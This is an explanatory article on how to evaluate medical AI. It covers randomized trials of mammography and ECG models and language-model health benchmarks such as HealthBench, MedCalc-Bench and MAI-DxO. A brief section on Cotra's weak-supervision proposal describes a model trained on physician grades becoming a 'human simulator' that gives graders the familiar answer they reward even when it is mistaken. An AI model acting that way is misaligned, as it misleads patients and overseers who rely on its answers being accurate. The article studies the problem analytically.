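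- **Consistency.** The outcome recorded for a treated patient is the one that the treatment in question would produce. If "intensive care" means different things at different hospitals, one estimate may not apply to all of them.
- **Ignorability.** Among patients with the same recorded facts, nothing else affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome.
- **Positivity.** Every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment.

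The pneumonia example violates positivity, because every patient with asthma went to intensive care. No method can estimate from those records alone how these patients would have done on a ward.

Now suppose doctors had kept ten of the 100 patients with asthma on the ward because they looked well, and one of them died. Positivity holds, but ignorability fails if the records don't include how well the patients looked. An analyst would estimate a 10% risk on the ward, when the risk for all patients with asthma is 20%. Data from more patients would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 20%.

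Researchers can test positivity, the assumption that similar patients had some chance of receiving each treatment, by counting how many received each one. However, the data cannot prove ignorability, the assumption that the records include every factor that influenced both treatment and outcome. Gottesman and colleagues therefore recommend asking clinicians what information guides their decisions and whether the records contain it. They also advise keeping new policies close to current practice, because the records include more similar patients who were treated that way.

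Another approach is to look for differences in treatment that are unrelated to the patient. Mullainathan and Obermeyer did this by comparing emergency department shifts. Their method does not require a complete record of why each doctor ordered a test.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which caregivers get a forecasting model, then comparing patient outcomes between the two groups to see whether the model helps.

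## Randomized trials: whether better labels lead to better care

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign patients to receive care with or without a model, then compare the two groups' outcomes. If the outcome measured differs from the label the model learned from, the model cannot succeed merely by repeating the mistakes in its labels. The result also depends on how clinicians use the model's output, including whether they ignore it.

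An accurate warning helps only if it changes a patient's care. Suppose 100 patients have a hidden disease and a model flags 80 of them. If physicians would have found 50 of the 80 anyway, the model can help only the other 30. If physicians follow up half of those 30 warnings, 15 more patients get a diagnosis, and if treatment saves one in five of them, the model has helped save three lives. A better model that flags 90 patients has ten points more sensitivity, but at the same rates it would save only one more life, even if physicians would have missed all ten of the additional patients.

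A positive trial can support three different claims:

- The model exceeds its labels, meaning that it is more accurate on its own than the experts who supplied them or would otherwise have done so.
- A clinician with the model is more accurate than a clinician without it.
- Patients or clinics do better when the model is part of the workflow.

The third claim can be true without the first, for example if a sepsis alert reminds staff to act on what they already suspect.

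### How MASAI divided the reading

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) took place in southwest Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial used Transpara, a commercial system. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that Transpara's developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 exams from over ten countries. Biopsies supplied the labels for more than 10,000 cancers. The developers also marked tumors on earlier mammograms where the cancer was visible but radiologists had missed it, so the training data corrected some of the radiologists' mistakes.

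Transpara gave each exam a score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it.

| Score | Radiologists | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | The score |
| 8–9 | One | The score and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | The score and marks |
| Highest 1% | Two | The same, with instructions to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm |

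Radiologists first read the images without the marks, but they knew the score from the start. The researchers wanted the score to influence the radiologists, expecting a low score to discourage false alarms and a high one to prevent missed cancers.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, software randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard mammogram reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, as do Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers.

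| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers while doing 44% fewer readings. The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors find between screenings. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported reading would not increase them by more than 20%. It met that goal narrowly, with a ratio of 0.88 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, which is compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) quotes a passage in which Gommers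 and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to show superiority. Nearly halving the reading without a measurable loss is still a benefit for a country short of radiologists.

Retrospective accuracy would have suggested a much larger effect on interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the same version of Transpara had given its top score of 10 to 45.0% of interval cancers in Norwegian records. But many healthy women also receive a 10, and a radiologist has to decide which women with that score to recall. Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, Transpara placed 490 in its highest-risk group. Despite the instructions, radiologists recalled only 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer. Some of the other 301 may also have had cancer, but nobody could tell at the time without further tests.

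### Extra cancers and overdiagnosis

Randomization allows a check on overdiagnosis that old records do not, because the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. If AI only helped radiologists find cancers earlier, fewer later diagnoses in the AI group should eventually offset the extra cancers found at screening.

After two years, the AI group had 65 more cancers in total, with 76 more at screening but 11 fewer between screenings. Combining the published counts shows which types of cancer make up the excess.

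| Cancer type | At screening: AI / standard | Between screenings: AI / standard | Total: AI / standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive, more aggressive subtypes | 98 / 77 | 43 / 59 | 141 / 136 |
| Other invasive | 172 / 140 | 32 / 30 | 204 / 170 |
| In situ (not yet invasive) | 68 / 45 | 7 / 4 | 75 / 49 |

Among the more aggressive subtypes, screening found 21 more cancers, and 16 fewer appeared between screenings. Earlier detection should produce roughly matching changes like these, although chance could account for some of the pattern.

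Almost all of the excess is in the other two rows. These cancers are more likely to be harmless, but they also tend to grow slowly, so if AI is finding them early, a drop in later diagnoses would take longer to appear. Without AI, radiologists might have found many of them at the next screening. MASAI covered only one screening round, so its results can't show whether the extra cancers were harmless or were found earlier.

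The tumor grades are also ambiguous. Both groups had three cases of the lowest-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the kind most likely to be harmless, and 12 of the 21 additional ductal cases were high-grade. Older detection software has a worse record. Lång and colleagues cite a study in which it raised detection of in situ cancers by 34% without finding more invasive ones. But 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers in MASAI were of the lowest grade.

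Overdiagnosis would also inflate the trial's sensitivity figure. If all 65 excess cancers were harmless, leaving them out would lower the AI group's sensitivity from 80.5% to 76.9%, and its lead would shrink from 6.7 points to 3.1.

Experts have interpreted the extra cancers differently. After the first report, commentators cited by medwireNews (2023) asked whether the additional in situ cases were overdiagnosis. An expert panel later argued in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and free of lymph node involvement, which suggested a real benefit. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because a harmless invasive tumor would usually be small and free of lymph node involvement too. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that neither overdiagnosis nor death from breast cancer was an endpoint.

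The next screening round could help show whether AI increases overdiagnosis, but only if the control group still gets standard reading. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already started using AI. If radiologists use AI to screen the control group next time, they will find the harmless tumors as well as those whose detection was delayed. The two groups' cancer totals would then converge even if overdiagnosis were common.

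England launched a larger trial in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. At the illustrative rates used earlier for breast screening, two groups of 350,000 would be enough to detect a 20% change in interval cancers, but detecting a similar change in deaths would take about twice as many women.

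Another trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used AI to choose women for a better test, MRI. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that among women with negative mammograms whom AI rated as high-risk, those who had an MRI had less than a fifth the rate of "early detection failure" of those who did not. AI had selected both groups, so the comparison supports giving these women an MRI but does not show that AI selects women better than another method, such as family history, would.

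### EAGLE and the search for weak hearts

The EAGLE trial, published by Xiaoxi Yao and colleagues in 2021, tested a model trained on results from a better test, the echocardiogram. Like EchoNext, the model predicts an echocardiogram result from an ECG. It predicts a low ejection fraction, which means the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat.

The trial randomized groups of primary care clinicians instead of individual patients. If the model flagged a patient, clinicians in the intervention group received an email suggesting an echocardiogram. They received further emails if they neither ordered one nor explained why not, according to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*. The main outcome was a new diagnosis of an ejection fraction of 50% or less. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms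 for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* gives figures for the more serious cases, those with an ejection fraction of 40% or less.

| | Usual care | Clinicians received alerts |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 11,068 | 11,573 |
| Had an echocardiogram | 18.2% | 19.2% |
| Had an ejection fraction of 40% or less | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Patients flagged by the model | 664 | 692 |
| Flagged patients who had an echocardiogram | 38.1% | 49.6% |
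| Share of those echocardiograms showing 40% or less | 22.7% | 22.1% |

Among flagged patients, these percentages correspond to about 57 diagnoses with usual care (8.6%) and 76 with alerts (11.0%). The alerts led to roughly 80 extra echocardiograms, about a fifth of which found the condition. The patients tested because of the alerts were therefore about as likely to have a weak heart as the flagged patients whom clinicians would have tested anyway. This is indirect evidence that the model detected something clinicians had missed. The trial also partly addresses the problem of selective labels, because it produced test results for patients who would otherwise have had none, but half of the flagged patients still had no echocardiogram.

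Flagged patients account for only about half of the overall increase in serious cases. The emails concerned only flagged patients, so the rest of the increase may be due to chance or to differences between the groups of clinicians.

Later trials support the main result. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* combined EAGLE with a trial of 13,631 hospital patients in Taiwan and one of 1,195 pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria. New diagnoses of low ejection fraction were 36% more common with the model (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%), and results were consistent across the three trials.

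In the Taiwanese hospital trial (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025), alerts mainly led to more consultations with cardiologists. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* reports that these consultations made echocardiograms more likely to find disease without increasing their number. The review adds that neither this trial nor EAGLE was designed to show that patients benefit. Both counted diagnoses made with the kind of test that had supplied the model's labels. Drugs for a weak heart are effective, so earlier diagnosis probably helps some patients, but these trials did not measure how much.

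### A Taiwanese trial that counted deaths

Lin and colleagues (2024) tested an ECG model trained on whether patients later died. The trial covered 15,965 patients of 39 physicians in Taiwan. Physicians received the model's report for a randomly chosen half of the patients, along with a warning if the model predicted a high risk of death.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that 3.6% of patients in the intervention group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% in the control group. This is about one fewer death per 143 patients. The relative risk was 0.84, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.98 if the groups were equal in size, so the true effect could be substantial or very small.

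Most of the reduction was among high-risk patients, who died at a 31% lower rate when their physicians received the warnings (hazard ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.90). The researchers had planned this analysis in advance, and the warnings concerned only these patients, so a real effect should appear in this group.

*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a trial in which 0.2% of high-risk patients in the intervention group died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% in the control group. A twelvefold reduction from a warning message is implausibly large, and chance probably exaggerated it. The review notes that several of the trial's researchers declared a financial interest in the system.

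The trial compared deaths between the two groups instead of measuring the model's accuracy, so it avoids the problem that van Amsterdam and colleagues described, and lives saved count in the model's favor. However, the same physicians treated both groups. If the warnings taught them to recognize dangerous ECGs, control patients would have benefited too, and the trial would underestimate the effect. If the warnings instead drew attention or intensive care beds away from control patients, the trial would overestimate it. Randomizing whole hospitals would reduce both problems.

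The result also needs repeating. It was the only trial in the internal medicine review that reported lower mortality as its primary outcome.

### Which claims the trials support

| Trial | Model exceeds its labels | Clinician with model exceeds clinician alone | Workflow improves outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Not tested | Yes, in cancers found | Less reading and no clear change in interval cancers; effect on deaths unknown |
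| EAGLE | Indirect evidence | Yes, in new diagnoses | Not tested |
| Taiwanese mortality trial | Not tested | Not measured | Fewer deaths, in one trial |

Testing the first claim requires scoring the model by itself. ScreenTrustCAD, a mammography study in which AI and radiologists read the same exams, came closer to this. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). This supports the claim that AI can match a pair of experts at finding cancer, but not that it exceeds them.

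Even the Taiwanese trial, which has the strongest outcome, cannot show that training on deaths caused the benefit, because a warning based on age and blood pressure might have prompted the same extra care. To test the label itself, researchers would need to compare two models with the same inputs and the same kind of alert, one trained on experts' opinions and the other on outcomes. None of these trials did that. Researchers could run both models on every patient and randomize only the patients on whom the models disagreed, since the others would receive the same advice either way.

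## Language models: physician graders and confirmed diagnoses

The mammography and ECG models in these trials each learned one narrow task from medical data. A large language model has already learned from a great deal of medical text before physicians label any of its answers. While a retinal network learns to detect retinopathy entirely from graded photographs, a language model may already be able to give good advice about chest pain, in which case physicians' labels only have to get it to produce that advice.

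This may be partly how GPT-4 outperformed the much weaker models that supervised it. But if physicians give high grades to a familiar, mistaken answer, training will draw out that answer even from a model that could have given a better one. The model then becomes a "human simulator" of its graders.

### Cotra's proposal

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed that safety researchers study this problem using existing models. Her main example was GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. It had learned a lot about symptoms and remedies, and Cotra thought it might be able to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But OpenAI had trained it to continue text, not to give the best advice it could.

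Cotra wanted researchers to choose tasks where a model might outdo the people training it and where no formula could score the answers. Health advice was one such task. The board game Go did not qualify because its rules determine who won, although programs play it better than any human. She also expected some models to become better than their human graders, who would then need help, for example from models that explain their decisions or from methods that break a hard question into easier ones.

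One critic asked why developers shouldn't just train GPT-3 on expert medical advice. That would work for matching the experts, but Cotra wanted to exceed them. The critic's more fundamental objection was that GPT-3 might have absorbed good advice and nonsense without any way to tell them apart, so trainers would have to supply the truth from outside the model. The critic suspected that real models fall somewhere between this extreme and Cotra's picture.

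In Cotra's example, laypeople were the weak supervisors, and doctors could check the results. Within a few years, models had improved so much that doctors themselves might be the weak supervisors.

### HealthBench

In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well chatbots answer health questions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that some conversations were synthetic and others came from people trying to make models fail.

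Physicians wrote a checklist for each conversation. TechRound reports a total of 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. Meeting a criterion can earn up to 10 points, while harmful advice loses points. Suppose a user describes crushing chest pain, and the checklist gives 10 points for advising them to call an ambulance, 6 for asking about breathlessness and 4 for using plain language, but deducts 5 for suggesting an antacid first. An answer that recommends the ambulance in plain language but suggests trying the antacid first earns 9 of 20 points, a score of 0.45. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, grades the answers.

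OpenAI also had physicians write answers, either alone or by editing a model's answer. In the first tests, in September 2024, physicians working alone scored lowest, but those editing could improve the answers of the models available then. By April 2025, physicians could no longer improve the newer models' answers, and unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians'. The best model's score nearly doubled, from 0.32 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 0.60 for o3.

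Because physicians wrote the criteria, this result means the models met physicians' standards more fully than physicians did in their own answers. That is an achievement, since people can often recognize a good answer they would not have produced. But correct advice earns no points if no physician put it on the checklist, and a model could lose points for correcting an outdated belief that most physicians hold. The format also favors the models because, as OpenAI acknowledges, doctors don't normally write chat-style replies to medical questions.

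A successor, *HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), deals with some of these problems. It used tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT at work, such as writing documents or asking for advice about a patient's care. At least three physicians wrote and adjudicated the criteria for each task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 beat physicians who had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The team had picked tasks that were hard for OpenAI's own models, which makes the lead more impressive. The reference standard is still physicians' opinion, so it includes any mistakes they share.

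### How often the physicians agreed

OpenAI checked the grading by having physicians judge whether particular answers met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because the physicians said "met" 77% of the time. Two people who said "met" at random that often would disagree on 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The physicians' agreement was therefore only about a third of the way from chance to perfect. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, with both figures between 55% and 75%. This makes it a reasonable substitute for one more physician, but not a way to settle physicians' disagreements.

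Modeling strict and lenient doctors separately, which helped with retinal grades, would help little here. Differences in physicians' leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgments, and removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation. The other 81.8% depended on the particular case, which includes real differences in the quality of the answers as well as disagreement about them.

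Borgohain and Mariathas found one cause that developers could address. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation left out relevant information or used ambiguous wording, but did not change when the medical evidence itself was uncertain. Supplying the missing details might therefore reduce disagreement, but not by much, because this factor explained only about 3% of the variation.

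It is also hard to predict which judgments need a second opinion. Borgohain and Mariathas used features such as the length and wording of the text to predict disagreement, and achieved an AUROC of only 0.58. Raghu and colleagues achieved 0.78 for retinal photographs.

### A benchmark with wrong answers

Physicians' time is expensive, so developers increasingly use language models to produce labels as well as grade answers. MedCalc-Bench, released in 2024, tests whether a model can read a patient's notes and calculate a standard medical score, such as one for the severity of a head injury. It has about 11,000 questions covering 55 calculators. To produce the labels, GPT-3.5 matched notes with calculators, GPT-4 extracted the necessary facts, and scripts calculated the answers.

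In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) looked for mistakes in these answers in two ways. First, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model with web access, check how the original pipeline had reached each of the 1,047 test answers. They ran every check five times and flagged an answer if at least four runs found a clinically important error. This flagged 279 answers (26.6%). A physician reviewed seven of them and agreed each time.

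They then had Gemini recalculate the answers without seeing the originals, with the option of replying that the notes did not allow an answer. This time, 286 of the original answers (27.3%) either differed from the new ones by more than 5% or were for questions that Gemini marked unanswerable. The two results are close, but the same model produced both, so they confirm each other less strongly than they appear to.

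Some of the mistakes were obvious on inspection. GPT-4 had apparently mistaken a hemoglobin reading of 17.1 for albumin, a different blood protein that cannot reach that level. One script counted part of a coma score twice and produced 16 instead of 12, on a scale that stops at 15. One question required a correction for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was dangerously low.

Three physicians then worked out 50 of the answers themselves, mostly without seeing either version. Their answers matched Gemini's 37 times and the originals 10 times. Ye and colleagues had chosen cases where the two versions differed widely, so these figures don't apply to the whole benchmark. They estimate that, even if every answer the recalculation had not flagged was correct, about 20% of the original answers in the full test set were wrong, compared with at most 9% of the new ones.

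Only one physician worked on each case, so the study could not measure how often physicians would have disagreed. They might have disagreed fairly often, because many questions had more than one defensible answer. Some notes covered weeks of illness, with no indication of which day the score should describe. Other questions depended on the choice of guideline. An older American rule converts 80 mg of methadone a day to 960 mg of morphine, while the current one converts it to 376 mg.

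Ye and colleagues also tested how training on wrong answers affects a model. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rewarding one for matching the original answers and the other for matching Gemini's. They scored both against Gemini's answers on the 887 test questions where Gemini's repeated runs had agreed.

| | Agreement with Gemini's answers |
|---|---|
| The original answers themselves | 67.8% |
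| Model trained on original answers | 62.6% |
| Model trained on Gemini's answers | 71.4% |

The first row follows from the 286 mismatches. The model trained on the original answers fell slightly short of its labels. A faulty script makes systematic errors, which a model can learn. But Qwen3-8B is a small model, and a stronger student might have done better.

The nine-point gap between the two copies probably overstates the benefit of better labels. Gemini supplied both the new training answers and the reference standard, so the second copy could score higher just by learning Gemini's conventions, such as which day's readings to use. Also, the correct answer to 66 of the 887 questions (7.4%) was "not available". The copy trained on the original labels was never rewarded for that reply, so these questions alone could account for most of the gap. Ye and colleagues suggest reading the gap cautiously,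 as a measure of how far a benchmark result can move when only the labels change.

The errors also affect published comparisons. Ye and colleagues present evidence that Anthropic used the uncorrected version when it reported results for Claude for Healthcare, a set of medical tools.

### Hard cases with known diagnoses

Some tests avoid physicians' grades by using patients whose final diagnosis is known. In the Microsoft study *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built one from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A physician or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case supplies the results. Another model compares the final answer with the published diagnosis and counts the answer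 as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment.

Both models could introduce errors. If a player orders a test that the published case does not mention, the first model invents a plausible result. Because the model knows the diagnosis, the invented result could reveal it. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and found eight potential problems, none of which revealed the diagnosis. They also graded 112 final answers and disagreed with the automated judge on five. In four of those, they thought the judge had been too strict.

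Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five physicians. They keep a ranked list of possible diseases, choose tests, argue against the leading theory, question the cost and check the work. In one case, a patient became ill in the hospital while being treated for alcohol withdrawal. OpenAI's o3, working alone, treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis after $3,431 of tests and visits. MAI-DxO asked whether the patient had drunk hand sanitizer. He had, and the system confirmed it for $795.

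In 2025 the most accurate version of MAI-DxO solved 85.5% of the cases, while 21 general physicians averaged 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that there were too few physicians and that they worked without textbooks or colleagues. Microsoft had barred them from searching online because the published cases and their answers could be found there.

The version published in *Science* in October 2026, announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), partly addresses this criticism. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians solved 22% of the hard cases without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources, compared with 83% for MAI-DxO. References helped physicians considerably but closed less than a quarter of the gap. On a separate set of more typical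 emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The comparison still leaves out specialists, to whom a general physician would refer many of these patients. The hard cases also include no healthy patients, so they can't be used to measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that isn't there. And they have their own selection problem, because journals publish them as solved cases, which excludes any that no one solved.

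Most of the system's success comes from the underlying language model. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian news report, gives these results for the hard cases:

| Language model | Alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% |

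On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO made little difference to either GPT model. MAI-DxO gives the language model instructions and does not retrain it, so the published diagnoses were used only as a reference standard, not as training labels. The results are good evidence that a language model can be more accurate than individual general physicians. They don't show how the model became that accurate, or whether physicians' grades helped or hurt its accuracy during its earlier training.

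### Whether the models had seen the answers

A language model might also solve a published case because it memorized the case during training. The journal's cases are behind a paywall, but Nori and colleagues accept that some developers may have trained on them, so they set aside the 56 newest cases, from 2024 and 2025. Most of these were published after the tested models' training data ended. The AI systems did at least as well on them as on the older cases, which is strong evidence that memorization did not explain the 2025 results.

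That check does not necessarily cover later models such as GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026 and could have been trained on all 304 cases. But GPT-5.5 working alone scored lower than the older GPT-5, which is some evidence that it had not memorized the answers.

The other benchmarks carry different risks. OpenAI wrote new conversations for HealthBench, so the first models it tested could not have learned the checklists from public sources. It then published all the test data, and later models may have learned from it. A model that had memorized the original MedCalc-Bench answers would score well on the uncorrected version by repeating the mistakes.

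Private hospital records offer better protection. In April 2026, Brodeur and colleagues published a study in *Science* that used the charts of 76 emergency patients in Boston. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI reasoning model at three points, from the patient's arrival to admission (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients*, 2026). At each point, the model and two physicians listed up to five possible diagnoses. Another physician had read the whole chart to establish the correct diagnosis.

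The model's list included the correct diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 67.1% of cases at arrival, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for the two physicians, according to epocrates. That is 51 patients for the model and 42 for the better physician. Treating their answers as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4 to 27 percentage points for the model's lead over the better physician, so chance could explain it. The model was still slightly ahead of the physicians after the emergency physician's examination, but no longer ahead when patients were admitted.

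Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, objected to headlines saying that AI had beaten emergency doctors. In You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, she points out that both physicians in the comparison practiced internal medicine. They did worse than the AI at the stages emergency doctors usually handle and matched it at admission, where internists do most of their work.

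Her other main criticism concerns what the study counted as success. An emergency doctor's first task is to rule out conditions that could kill the patient. For chest pain, a good list might include several rare but deadly causes and leave out heartburn, even if heartburn is the most likely answer. That list would count as wrong in the study. Panthagani suggests measuring how often the model misses a deadly condition, which could reverse the ranking even with the same patients and confirmed diagnoses.

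The model and the physicians it was compared with also worked from notes that nurses and doctors had already written, so the staff had already decided what to ask, examine and record. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO directly as well as receive their usual care, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. Where the two differ, researchers will need to follow the patients until the diagnosis is clear to find out which was right.
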